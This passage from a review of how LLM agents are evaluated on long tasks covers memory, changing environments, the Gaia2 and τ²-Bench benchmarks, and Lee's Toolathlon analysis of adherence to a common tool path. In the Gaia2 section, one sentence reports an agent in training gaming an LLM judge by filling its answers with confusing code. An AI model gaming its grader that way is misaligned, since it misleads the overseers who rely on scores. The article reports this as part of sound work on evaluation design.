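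Keeping to an early instruction matters most for staying on an acceptable path. For example, a customer might say at the start that she can't land after 6 p.m., but the agent may not choose a flight until much later. A drop in compliance on longer tasks doesn't prove that the agent forgot, because longer tasks also involve more decisions and more chances to go wrong. A better test compares two versions of the same run, one of which repeats the instruction just before the decision. If the agent complies only when the instruction is repeated, the original instruction had stopped affecting its choices by that point. If it fails in both versions, it either can't apply the instruction or gives something else priority.

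Huang and colleagues use a similar control to test memory across runs. The agent learns from a run with a particular kind of failure, then from other runs without it, and finally faces a similar failure itself. In text adventures played by Qwen3-32B, most of the memory systems avoided the failure much less often when nine unrelated runs followed the relevant one than when none did. ReMem, which selects and condenses what it stores, was the best system after nine unrelated runs. It avoided the failure 36.4% of the time when the lesson came from the same run it was now replaying. An agent with no memory of earlier runs avoided the target failure in 30.1% of all the text-adventure tests.

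Remembering a lesson can also make an agent perform worse, because the path that worked last time may be wrong in a new situation. When the lesson came from a different part of the game and was still fresh, the agent made less progress with every memory system than without one. Huang and colleagues found that the agents applied their experience too rigidly.

Memory across runs also differs from memory within a run. GPT-4.1 was not much better than Qwen3-32B at avoiding the target failure, but with most memory systems it repeated the failure fewer times after the first occurrence. The avoidance scores are only moderately reliable, since the automatic labels were 81.8% accurate when checked against annotations by people and a language model.

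### Changing environments

Tools may fail, a user may change something the agent relies on, and new information may arrive mid-run. The simplest test is to cause a failure on purpose. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest injecting errors or empty results into an agent's tool calls and measuring how often it handles them properly, by retrying, switching to another tool or explaining the problem to the user. Other tests change the layout of a web page while the agent is using it.

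A fixed reference path is a poor standard when the environment changes, because the agent may have to leave the path to complete the task. In the earlier flight-change example, the reference plan is R→F→C→U (retrieve the reservation, search for flights, look up the card, update the booking). If the flight sells out during the conversation, the update fails. One agent then searches again, gets the customer's agreement to another flight and updates the booking. Its tool calls, R→F→C→U→F→U, contain all three reference edges and two others, so precision is 3/5, recall is 1 and edge F1 is 0.75. Another agent gives up after the failed update. It scores 1 because its calls match the reference exactly, even though the customer has no flight.

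In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) deal with this by attaching the expected actions to events. Their benchmark simulates a phone with 101 tools and twelve apps, such as email, a calendar and a taxi service. People wrote 800 scenarios, divided equally among five abilities: carrying out a series of changes, searching, handling ambiguous requests, adapting to events and acting on time. The researchers then made 320 more by adding noise to a subset of 160 or replacing the apps in that subset with other agents. Agents may take up to 200 steps.

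The simulation's clock keeps running while the model generates its answer. In one scenario, the user wants a family streaming password from his mother. The agent asks her in a chat app, and the user then tells it to forward the password to his father as soon as it arrives. While the agent is looking through the chats, her reply comes by email. The agent has to stop searching, open the email and forward the password. The adaptability scenarios also include events that result from the agent's earlier actions, and they add misleading events to tempt it into the wrong response.

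The grading program ignores what the agent reads and compares the changes it makes with the smallest set that would solve the task. Independent changes can come in any order, but a change that depends on another must come after it. Identifiers must match exactly, while an LLM judge compares the text of messages. On 450 runs labelled by people, the program matched the human labels 98% of the time, against 72% for an LLM judge alone. The researchers had to strengthen the program after an agent in training learned to fill its answers with complicated code that confused the judge.

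This method lets an agent explore freely but is strict about corrections. The agent must make exactly as many calls to each state-changing tool as the reference does. If it puts an appointment in the wrong place, deletes it and adds it correctly, the calendar ends up right but the run fails. Froger and colleagues consider it a safety advantage that the program distinguishes a corrected mistake from a run that was right the first time. However, some agents therefore fail Gaia2 for recoveries that Duan and colleagues would count as successes. In the version with available answers, each stage of a scenario starts only if the agent passed the previous one, so an agent cannot fix an earlier mistake in a later stage. The program also accepts only one way of making each change, so an agent fails if it sends a message through a different app from the one in the reference.

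| Success per run on Gaia2 | Carrying out changes | Adapting to events | Noise | Acting on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 13.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 30.2% | 28.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 40.4% | 35.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1% | 42.1% | 31.2% | 8.5% |

More reasoning improved GPT-5's scores on everything in this table except acting on time. The timed scenarios last up to five minutes, and the agent has to act no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. When the researchers stopped the clock while the model reasoned, GPT-5's score at the highest reasoning setting rose from zero to 34.4%. Much of the failure therefore came from slowness, and the actions themselves may have been sound. The 40.4% score for adapting to events includes runs that failed before any event arrived, so it understates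 how often the agent responded correctly after one did.

These scores come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now. The benchmark is still in use. For example, *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) evaluates agents on 128 of the benchmark's scenarios.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom section in which the user changes the environment. The agent helps a simulated customer whose phone isn't working properly. It can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode or restart the phone. The agent therefore has to work out what is wrong, ask the customer to do something, and use the result to decide what to try next.

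The tasks are built from small faults. Each fault comes with functions that create it, tool calls that fix it, and checks on the final state, such as whether the phone has a connection. Combining the faults produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. Scoring in the telecom section uses only the final checks, so the agent and the customer can fix the faults in any way that works.

Barres and colleagues also measured how much of the difficulty came from working through another person. They gave the agent a written summary of the problem and control of all the tools, including the customer's. GPT-4.1 succeeded 18 percentage points more often in this version, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded 25 points more often. Both models also did better when they had to work with the customer but received the full list of tool calls that would solve the problem, and o4-mini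 improved more. In the normal version, success fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The simulated customer caused some of the failures, since it made a mistake serious enough to prevent success in 6% of the telecom conversations the researchers checked.

### When the dimensions meet in one run

In a real task, an agent needs all of these abilities at once. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should score the components separately and also assess how they work together.

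The customer in the earlier example can't land after six. When her flight sells out, the agent notices the failed update, searches again and books her on a flight that lands at seven. A test of adaptation might give the agent full marks for finding another flight. A grader that checks plans would record the violated constraint as a planning error. But the agent may have stopped taking into account what she said at the start, in which case better planning would not have helped.

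Separate scores are also consistent with a wide range of success rates on the whole task. Suppose an agent's memory, planning and error recovery each work in 90% of runs, and the task needs all three. The agent succeeds in 90% of runs if all three always fail together, but in only 70% if no two ever fail in the same run. An agent could also do better than 90% if one ability can make up for another, for example by rereading the conversation before it pays for a ticket.

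In Huang and colleagues' results, a single ability and the task outcome did not always improve together. In the text adventures, ReMem raised the share of target failures that Qwen3-32B avoided from 30.1% to 43.1%, but its progress in the game barely changed (23.5% to 23.8%). In a grid-navigation task, the same system raised the win rate from 4.9% to 33.5%, while the share of target failures avoided fell from 24.0% to 14.6%. These measures can move separately because an agent can fail for reasons other than the target mistake, or find another way to win despite making it.

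To find out which ability failed, an evaluator can restart a run from just before the mistake and change one thing. In the flight example, the evaluator could remind the agent of the six o'clock limit and let it choose again. The agent might choose differently on a second try even without the reminder, so the evaluator would need to repeat the choice many times both with and without it.

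## Repeated runs of the same model on the same task

Evaluators can also repeat a whole run and compare the successes with the failures. When the same model repeats the same task, neither the model's general ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why some runs succeed and others fail. In a February 2026 preprint, Lee made this comparison using published runs from Toolathlon to test whether successful runs stay closer to the usual path than failed ones.

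### Toolathlon and its mixed outcomes

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark that tests agents on work spanning several applications. It has 108 tasks and 604 tools from 32 applications, which range from Gmail and Notion to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In one task, the agent must find students' assignments in an email inbox and grade them on Canvas, a teaching platform. The instructions are often vague, as real requests are, and the applications start with realistic contents, such as courses with dozens of students. A script for each task checks the final result.

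Runs in *The Tool Decathlon* take about 20 turns on average, but the number varies by model, according to Li and colleagues. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 26.8 turns, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time with a 38.6% success rate, averaged 20.2.

Lee analysed 7,003 runs by 22 models, which attempted each task three times. A "unit" is one model on one task, and 2,286 units had all three runs.

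| Result of the three runs | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 286 | 12.5% |
| Two succeed | 248 | 10.8% |
| One succeeds | 267 | 11.7% |
| All fail | 1,485 | 65.0% |

The 515 units in the middle two rows (22.5% of all units) have mixed outcomes. They contain 763 of the 1,621 successful runs, so nearly half of all successes came from a model that also failed the same task. They contain only 782 of the 5,237 failed runs (15%). The other 85% of failures came from models that never solved the task in three attempts, whereas Lee argues that many agent failures are failures of reliability, in which a model able to solve the task happens not to.

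Three attempts are too few to tell whether a model can solve a task. A model with a 20% chance of success fails all three independent runs about 51% of the time, so some of the units that always failed would probably have had mixed results with more runs.

### Measuring adherence to the common path

To measure how closely a run follows common practice, Lee compares its tools with the canonical path, meaning the tools that more than half of the successful runs used. For a task j, let S_j be the successful runs and T(r) the set of different tools that run r used. The canonical tool set is:

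C_j = { t : (number of runs in S_j that used t) / (number of runs in S_j) > 0.5 }

Adherence is then the Jaccard similarity between a run's tools and the canonical set, which is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either:

A(r, j) = |T(r) ∩ C_j| / |T(r) ∪ C_j|

A run scores 1 if it used exactly the canonical tools and 0 if it used none of them. Leaving out a canonical tool or using a non-canonical one lowers the score.

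The task git-milestone has three canonical tools: fetch_json fetches structured data, write_file writes a file, and claim_done declares the task finished. In one run, the model GLM-4.6 solved the task in six steps. In another, it began the same way but then switched to fetch_html, which fetches web pages. It made 32 further calls outside the canonical set and never wrote the file.

| Tools in the simplified run | In both sets | In either set | Adherence |
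|---|---|---|---|
| fetch_json, write_file, claim_done | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| fetch_json, fetch_html, claim_done | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| fetch_json, fetch_html | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Lee reports that GLM-4.6's adherence on this task differed by 0.694 between successful and failed runs, more than ten times the average difference across the study. The long series of stray calls affects the score less than one might expect, because each tool counts only once, however often the agent calls it. If all 32 calls had gone to fetch_html, adherence would be the same as after a single call.

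Adherence also depends on whether the agent finished. The tools for writing the output and declaring the task complete are used at the end, so a run that stops early misses them regardless of the path it took. A run that called fetch_json and then crashed would score 1/3 without using any tool outside the canonical set. Some of the difference in adherence may therefore be a result of failure, and none of the study's robustness checks excludes the finishing tools.

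The study also uses successful runs to define the standard by which it compares successes with failures. If a task has three successful runs, a tool must appear in at least two of them to become canonical. Each successful run therefore helps determine the standard it is scored against, while failed runs do not. Successful runs would tend to score higher even if the choice of tools had no effect on success.

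Lee avoids this circularity by leaving out the tested model's own runs when computing the canonical set. The main analysis also leaves out every other model in the same family, because related models may solve a task in the same idiosyncratic way. To score a Claude run, for example, the analysis uses only the successes of other companies' models, and it requires at least three of them. The separation is less complete for OpenAI, because Lee counts the GPT models, o3 and o4-mini as three families, so GPT-5's successes still help to define the canonical set for o3.

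### The adherence gap

For each mixed unit, Lee subtracts the average adherence of the failed runs from that of the successful runs. The average gap across 488 units is +0.060, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.077. The other 27 units are excluded because they had too few successes by other families to define a path.

In units with mixed outcomes, adherence averages 0.644 for successful runs and 0.585 for failed ones, a difference of roughly one tool. For example, a run that uses seven of the eight canonical tools and three others scores 7/11, or 0.64. If it uses one more tool outside the canonical set, it scores 7/12, or 0.58. In a regression on the mixed-outcome runs, a 0.060 increase in adherence is associated with a 5.3 percentage point higher chance of success.

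Lee recalculated the gap in several ways to rule out other explanations.

| Version of the comparison | Gap | 95% interval | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical set from all models | +0.082 | 0.059 to 0.105 | 505 |
| Leaving out the tested model | +0.067 | 0.050 to 0.084 | 495 |
| Leaving out its whole family (main result) | +0.060 | 0.043 to 0.077 | 488 |
| Adjusted for run length | +0.053 | 0.037 to 0.071 | 481 |
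| Without the most influential task | +0.050 | 0.033 to 0.066 | 471 |
| Generic tools only | +0.036 | 0.022 to 0.051 | 473 |

Circularity and family habits account for about a quarter of the original gap (first three rows). Adjusting for length matters because longer runs tend to use more tools, which changes their overlap with any reference set. Requiring a tool to appear in more than 40%, 60% or 70% of successful runs, instead of more than half, made little difference, with gaps between +0.055 and +0.062.

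The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that successful agents share a subtle strategy. It leaves out tools whose names identify the subject of the task, such as the Notion tools in a Notion task. An agent that never opens Notion will struggle to update a Notion page, so it is unsurprising that such runs fail. These tools make up only 13.5% of the canonical set on average, but the gap is 40% smaller without them. A smaller gap remains among tools that many tasks share, such as those for reading and writing files, so failing to use obviously necessary tools doesn't explain the whole gap.

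The confidence intervals treat each of the 488 units as a separate observation, but many units share a task, so they are not fully independent. A rough check using Lee's published per-task results counts each of the 67 tasks as one observation and gives an average gap of +0.068, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.09. The association therefore does not depend on counting several models on one task as independent evidence, though this check does not show whether leaving the path causes the failure.

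The study also provides little evidence about the hardest tasks, because only 74 of the 108 tasks had the three successful runs needed to compute a canonical set. Lee reports that the sets stabilize after three to five successes by different models, but one agent's choice can still add or remove a tool from a set based on three runs.

### Success away from the common path

Successful runs are more adherent on average, but adherence is a poor guide to whether a particular run succeeded. Successful runs were more adherent than failed ones in 59.8% of the mixed units, and equally or less adherent in the other 40% (about 196 units). Always guessing that the more adherent runs in a unit succeeded would therefore be about 10 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss. The confidence interval implies that the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.19 across units, three times the average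 gap.

Models that solved a task in all three runs averaged an adherence of only 0.665, barely higher than the 0.644 for successful runs in mixed units. Models that failed all three averaged 0.525. Lee takes the rise across the groups as a sign that the pattern extends beyond mixed units, but the groups contain different models and tasks, so this comparison lacks the main advantage of the study's design, which is comparing runs of the same model on the same task.

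The canonical set is a composite of many runs, and no single run has to match it exactly. An agent that uses all three canonical tools for git-milestone and also lists the files in a folder scores 0.75, even though the extra step is harmless. The score doesn't show whether an extra step was harmless, part of a confused search, or a necessary check that most other agents skipped. An average of 0.644 therefore doesn't mean that a third of a typical successful run consisted of wrong turns.

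Agents can also vary their path without becoming unreliable. Lee computed the standard deviation of adherence across the three runs in each unit. It averaged 0.109 in mixed units and 0.086 in units where every run succeeded. The difference is statistically significant, but adherence still varied about four-fifths as much in the units that always succeeded as in the mixed ones. It was nearly constant (a standard deviation below 0.05) in 33% of the units that always succeeded. Equal scores don't establish that these runs followed nearly identical tool sequences, as Lee describes them, because two runs can each depart from the canonical set in a different way.

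#### Tasks with several good routes

Successful runs don't always resemble each other. Lee compared them in pairs and found an average similarity above 0.6 on 58% of tasks, which the study describes as having strong canonical paths. On the remaining tasks, successful agents differed more in the tools they used.

Lee acknowledges that a majority rule fits poorly when a task has two equally good routes, and argues that this makes the study conservative by pulling the gap toward zero. In an invented example, an agent can find a product's price by searching the web or by querying the shop's database. Both routes use the same three tools to read the request, save the answer and declare the task finished, and each route also needs two tools of its own.

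| Tools used | Adherence if successes split 5–5 | Adherence if they split 6–4 for web search |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tools and web search | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Shared tools and database | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Shared tools and both routes | 0.43 | 0.71 |

With an even split, neither route has a majority, so the canonical set contains only the three shared tools, and both good routes score 3/5. If one more agent in ten chooses the web route, its two search tools become canonical, and the database route drops to 3/7. An agent that switches between the two routes then scores higher than one that uses only the database route.

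The study's argument for conservatism holds if both routes are equally likely to succeed. If the database route fails more often, perhaps because its tools are harder to use, runs on the majority route will both succeed more often and score higher on adherence. The difference in adherence between successful and failed runs would then reflect a choice between two coherent plans rather than an agent gradually straying from its plan.

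The difference in adherence between successful and failed runs followed no simple pattern across tasks. On subway-planning, where successful runs had an average similarity of only 0.393, failed runs were more adherent by 0.115 across 12 units. On ipad-edu-price, successful runs were even less similar to each other (0.377), but they were more adherent than failed runs by 0.223. Failed runs were more adherent on 13 of the 67 tasks, though usually by a very small amount.

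Lee also found larger gaps on shorter tasks (a correlation of −0.25) and on tasks with fewer different tools (−0.30), and suggests that agents have less chance to recover on a short task. The formula could also explain these larger gaps, because one extra tool lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.75 when the canonical set has three tools, but only to 0.91 when it has ten. The same mistake produces a larger gap on a task with few tools, whether or not the agent could have recovered.

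#### Why the measure ignores order

The study's "canonical path" is an unordered set of tools, so an agent that writes a file before fetching the data gets the same adherence score as one that fetches the data first. Node F1, described earlier for plans, has the same limitation. Lee chose sets to capture which tools a run visited without prescribing a sequence, which avoids penalising harmless reorderings.

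Measures that take order into account gave similar but statistically weaker results. Lee thinks this is likely because variation between the runs in a unit is sparser at the level of sequences. Another possible explanation is that successful agents agree more on which tools a task needs than on when to use them. Either way, the study provides better evidence about the choice of tools than about the order of steps.

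The measure also ignores a tool's arguments and results. An agent can open the wrong spreadsheet with the right tool, or write an empty file, and still get a perfect score. Repeated calls to the same tool aren't counted either. Agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, and Lee found a similar rate in successful and failed runs. Adherence doesn't show whether a retry corrected the arguments or repeated the same mistake.

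### Differences between model families

In ten of the eleven families, the gap ranged from +0.025 for Kimi to +0.155 for MiniMax, and it was statistically significant for Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and MiniMax. DeepSeek's gap was only +0.004 across 54 units, so Lee describes the effect as positive in ten of eleven families in some passages and in all eleven in others.

The DeepSeek result could be due to chance. If DeepSeek's gaps varied as much from unit to unit as those in the whole sample, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to just under +0.06. That range includes Claude's gap of +0.048, so the result does not show that DeepSeek's models behave differently.

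If the difference is real, it may be because DeepSeek's runs are longer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking supplied about 70% of the family's mixed units. On the March 2026 leaderboard of *The Tool Decathlon*, it averaged 43.7 turns, while the other models with published turn counts averaged 16.5 to 27.9. A model that tries many tools in every run will use some unusual ones in both successful and failed runs. It also has more turns to recover from a poor choice. The study did not test this explanation.

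The results for individual models show that two agents with similar success rates can differ in consistency. The last column of the table gives the mixed-outcome share, (pass@3 − pass^3) / pass@3. Of the tasks a model solved at least once in three runs, this is the proportion it also failed at least once.

| Model (2025 snapshot) | pass@3 | Success per run | pass^3 | Mixed-outcome share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
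| Claude 4.5 Opus | 57.4% | 43.5% | 30.6% | 46.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.9% | 38.6% | 20.4% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 54.6% | 35.2% | 16.7% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.5% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 48.9% |
| Grok-4-fast | 33.0% | 18.9% | 5.7% | 82.9% |
| o3 | 26.8% | 18.6% | 10.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Grok-4-fast and o3 both succeeded in about 19% of runs. Grok solved more tasks at least once, but the number of tasks that o3 solved in every run was nearly twice Grok's. DeepSeek solved almost as many tasks as Claude 4.5 Opus at least once, but only about half as many in all three runs.

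Lee concludes from the last column that weaker models are less consistent on the tasks they can solve. Low success rates alone would produce part of this pattern. A model with a 10% chance of success on every task would have mixed outcomes on almost 100% of the tasks it solved at least once, because it would hardly ever succeed three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, failed nearly every task. It had mixed outcomes on only 7.6% of all tasks, compared with 26.8% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so there was the least to compare among its runs.

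### Toolathlon's results in 2026

These scores date from the end of 2025. According to the benchmark's code page, HKUST-NLP's *The Tool Decathlon*, the developers added runs by Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.1 and two other models on 5 December 2025. The study includes all four models. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 54.6% on the *Tool Decathlon* leaderboard.

In June 2026 the developers released a final version, Toolathlon-Verified, after people had reviewed the instructions, expected answers and grading scripts. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for four of its models on this version, again with three runs per task.

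| Model (Toolathlon-Verified) | Success per run | pass@3 | pass^3 | Mixed-outcome share | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% | 16% | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% | 19% | 20.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 15% | 19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% | 22% | 24.5 |

The mixed-outcome shares are the published pass@3 minus pass^3. They are far lower than in 2025, and the rise in average success rate explains only part of the drop. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 80.6% chance of solving each task on every run, about 47% of tasks would have mixed outcomes. Instead it solved 79 tasks in all three runs, 15 in one or two, and 14 in none. Corrections to the benchmark may explain some of the change, since an unclear instruction or a faulty grading script can make a competent agent fail. Anthropic also ran the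 models on its own harness at the highest effort setting, so the 2025 and 2026 scores are not directly comparable.

Faults in the harness can create mixed outcomes. Opus 4.8 scores 76.2% on the official leaderboard, more than three points below Anthropic's figure. Anthropic attributes the difference to 11 of 324 attempts in which the developers' harness produced no trajectory and the leaderboard counted a failure. If one such attempt falls on a task that the model otherwise always solves, the model appears inconsistent even though it made no mistake. Lee partly avoided this problem by dropping units with fewer than three recorded runs.

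Inconsistency now accounts for fewer failures but a larger share of the total. Of Claude 4.5 Opus's 183 failed runs in the 2025 data, 45 (25%) were on tasks it solved in another run. For Claude Opus 5, it was 21 of 63, or a third. The developers published reference runs for eight models with Toolathlon-Verified, and these runs could be used to test the adherence gap again. But a model as consistent as Opus 5 would add only about 15 mixed units to that test, compared with 29 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

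## Whether drift causes failure and whether restarting a run would help

More mixed units would make the estimate of the adherence gap more precise, but they would not show that leaving the common path makes a run fail. Lee argues that it does. In Lee's account, random sampling pushes a capable agent off the path, each off-path call (a call to a tool outside the canonical set) makes another more likely, and these deviations build up until the run fails. Lee calls this process drift. If Lee is right, a monitor that detected drift in time could rescue the run by restarting it.

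### The argument for gradual drift

Lee treats repeated runs as a natural experiment. A model's three runs on a task start from identical inputs, and Lee assumes that sampling randomness is not systematically related to which runs would succeed. Lee then interprets the difference in adherence to the usual solution path between successful and failed runs as a cause of the difference in outcome.

To find out when successful and failed runs diverge, Lee measured the gap between them at five points in 454 mixed units. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one measured if successful and failed runs did not really differ.

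| Share of the run completed | Adherence gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | +0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | +0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | +0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | +0.039 | below 0.0001 |

Lee concludes that a single early mistake does not determine whether a run succeeds. The first tool call does not predict success either. When a model's runs on the same task started with different tools, those that started with the less common one still succeeded 51.3% of the time.

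Drift might also build up from one call to the next. In 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, an off-path call raised the chance that the next call was off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1% to about 41%. Lee compared calls within the same run, so the increase does not simply reflect some runs drifting more than others. The increase was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 points in successful ones.

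### Why the gap might appear late

The measurements show a late gap more clearly than a gradual one. About 60% of the final gap appears in the last quarter of the run, while the gap grows by only 0.004 between 25% and 75% of the run. A change of 0.003 makes the gap statistically significant between the halfway and three-quarter points, but that change is far too small to date the start of drift.

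A late jump would occur if some failed runs never reached the tools that finish a task. Suppose a task has five canonical tools, three for gathering information and two for writing the result and declaring the task complete. Three quarters of the way through, a successful run and a failed run have both used the first three tools and score 0.6. The successful run then uses the last two and scores 1, while the failed run stops at 0.6. If one failed run in ten ended this way and the other nine matched the successful runs exactly, the average gap would jump from zero to 0.04 without any drift. That is roughly the final gap in Lee's table.

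The final gap in the timing analysis is also about a third smaller than the 0.060 in Lee's main result. The timing analysis excludes runs with fewer than four tool calls and some units without enough successes from other model families, so part of the main gap may come from runs that stopped almost immediately and had no time to drift.

The lack of an early gap is also weak evidence against early mistakes, since adherence ignores mistakes in a tool's arguments.

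### Why off-path calls might cluster

Off-path calls can follow one another without one causing the next. If an agent has to read ten pages of a document and uses a PDF reader that most successful runs didn't need, all ten calls are off-path, but they result from a single decision. Retries of a failed tool, which were common, have the same effect. Analyzing only the calls where the agent switched tools would better test whether one off-path call leads to another.

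Even taken at face value, the coefficient implies short detours. If each call depends only on the one before it, an off-path call raises the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points one call later, 5.2 points (0.227²) two calls later, and 1.2 points three calls later. The average detour would last about 1.7 calls. The coefficient does not account for runs that stray much further, such as the GLM-4.6 run that made 32 calls outside the canonical set.

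If drift compounded, runs that left the path earlier should fail more often, because the drift would have more time to build up. Lee found almost no correlation between the timing of the first off-path call and success (−0.02). Lee treats this as evidence against the theory of an early wrong turn, but it counts equally against compounding drift.

Lee also reports that runs that left the path early had lower adherence even before they left it, and infers that they were already drifting. However, a run has by definition used only canonical tools until its first off-path call, so lower adherence before that call means that it has used fewer of them. This is expected when comparing a run that left the path at its third call with one that left at its tenth.

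### What random sampling leaves open

Random sampling makes the runs comparable at the start, but it then affects everything the agent does, including its reasoning and the arguments it gives to tools. Lee's assumption supports the claim that something during the run determined whether it succeeded or failed, but it doesn't show that adherence was the cause.

An obstacle could cause both the detour and the failure. For example, an agent enters the wrong course number on a teaching platform and gets an error. It tries three other tools to find the course, then gives up. In another run, the agent enters the right number and finishes the task with the usual tools. The failed run follows the usual path less closely, but the wrong number caused both the detour and the failure. Steering the agent back to the usual tools would not help unless it also corrected the number. A server that times out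 in one run and works in the next could produce the same pattern, and then the model's sampling would not be the cause.

Lee concedes that the study cannot rule out an unobserved difference between runs that raises both adherence and success. This concession is large because the paper's title calls deviation from the canonical path a "causal mechanism" of failure.

Lee proposes a more conclusive experiment. Toolathlon runs in containers, so researchers could copy a run at the 75% point and let one copy continue unchanged. In the other, they could either reset the agent to a series of canonical tool calls or send it a message recommending the canonical tools. A higher success rate among the altered copies would be good evidence that the intervention helped. To show that the canonical path caused the benefit, the researchers would also need a third copy with an equally disruptive reset or message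 that did not mention the canonical tools, since an interruption may help by itself.

### When failures begin

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, place the start of most failures much earlier than Lee's 75% point. They studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, where agents complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The runs came from seven models in three harnesses. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people read the run and finalized the labels. The labels mark the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

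Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign came around step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. There was often less time to recover in individual runs than these figures suggest, since the median interval between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked. By step 6 it was committed to building the site in the wrong folder, and the first error message came at step 23. Measuring adherence would not have revealed the mistake, because the agent used the same terminal throughout. In nearly a third of the decisive errors, the agent likewise acted on a false premise it had not checked.

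Early errors are compatible with Lee's late gap if agents change tools only after an earlier mistake starts causing problems. The gap would then be a symptom of failure. The two studies use different benchmarks, so this is only a possible way to reconcile their results.

The labels also depend on hindsight. "Beyond recovery" means that the agent did not recover, which doesn't prove that it could not have. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

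In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided hindsight by resuming failed runs from many steps and counting how often the agent then succeeded. They studied 47 failed coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, each limited to 100 steps. All 47 came from tasks the model had solved in two to six of eight attempts, so these failures resemble those in Lee's mixed units. They rebuilt the exact state of the computer at each chosen step and resumed each run about 331 times in total. The share of successful continuations from a step estimates the run's chance of success at that point.

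In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the lost chance of success. This supports Lee's view that many failures are gradual. But the largest drop in a run came early, at a median of 28% of the way through, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first code edit. The step where it occurred often looked ordinary. In one run, the agent's chance of success fell from about 28% to zero after a file search at step 6 led it to focus on the wrong part of the program.

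Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. At about two thirds of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The same was true at five of the ten tested steps that a human annotator had marked. This is a reason for caution about the step numbers in *Failure as a Process*, although Zhao and colleagues asked for the decisive error, which need not be the first.

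#### How success falls with task length

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measured how success changed as they lengthened tasks in four settings: web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it, not the number an agent takes. To lengthen a task, they added steps an agent could not skip or joined several tasks together. Each longer level kept the tasks from the level below and added new ones.

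Across more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, success declined slowly and then dropped sharply as tasks were extended. The sharp drop came after a few extensions for web agents, and later for agents working with operating systems and databases. Even small extensions made the robot tasks much harder.

If the chance of failure were the same for every task, the success rate would fall fastest at first, rather than hold steady and then collapse. With an 80% chance of success on each task, adding a second task would lower the overall success rate by 16 percentage points, while adding a fifth would lower it by about 8. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that planning errors and forgotten constraints became more prominent as tasks grew longer, which could explain the later collapse. The added tasks may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to length.

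This evidence does not show that long runs cause agents to fail. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 coding runs in which the usual association between longer runs and failure reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty. A monitor that restarted every long run could therefore interrupt agents doing necessary work.

### Lee's restart estimate

Lee proposes a monitor that would check runs in mixed units three quarters of the way through and restart the least adherent third. Lee estimates that restarting these runs would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%.

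Lee estimated the effect of restarting with a statistical model of the relationship between adherence and success, and did not restart any runs. For each flagged run, the statistical model predicts the chance of success at the run's actual adherence and at the adherence of successful runs by the same language model on the same task. The gain of 8.8 points therefore assumes that adherence causes success and that every restarted run would be as adherent as a successful one. A real restart would produce another random run, which might stray as far as the first.

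Restarting the same runs without any attention to the path might achieve about half of the estimated gain, because each task would get another attempt. Across the mixed units, 49.4% of runs succeeded. If fresh runs succeeded at that rate, replacing the flagged runs would add 4.5 points. This estimate is rough because the flagged runs may come disproportionately from harder tasks, where a fresh run would do worse than average.

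The gain also applies to few runs. If a third of the runs in mixed units gained 8.8 points, the success rate across those units would rise by 2.9 points. Mixed units make up 22.5% of all units, so the benchmark score would rise by about 0.7 points.

A company would find the monitor hard to use on new work. It would not know in advance which tasks have mixed outcomes, or when a run had reached 75% of its final length. It would also need several successful runs of the same task to define the canonical path, and by then it might already have a working solution.

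### When an intervention does more harm than good

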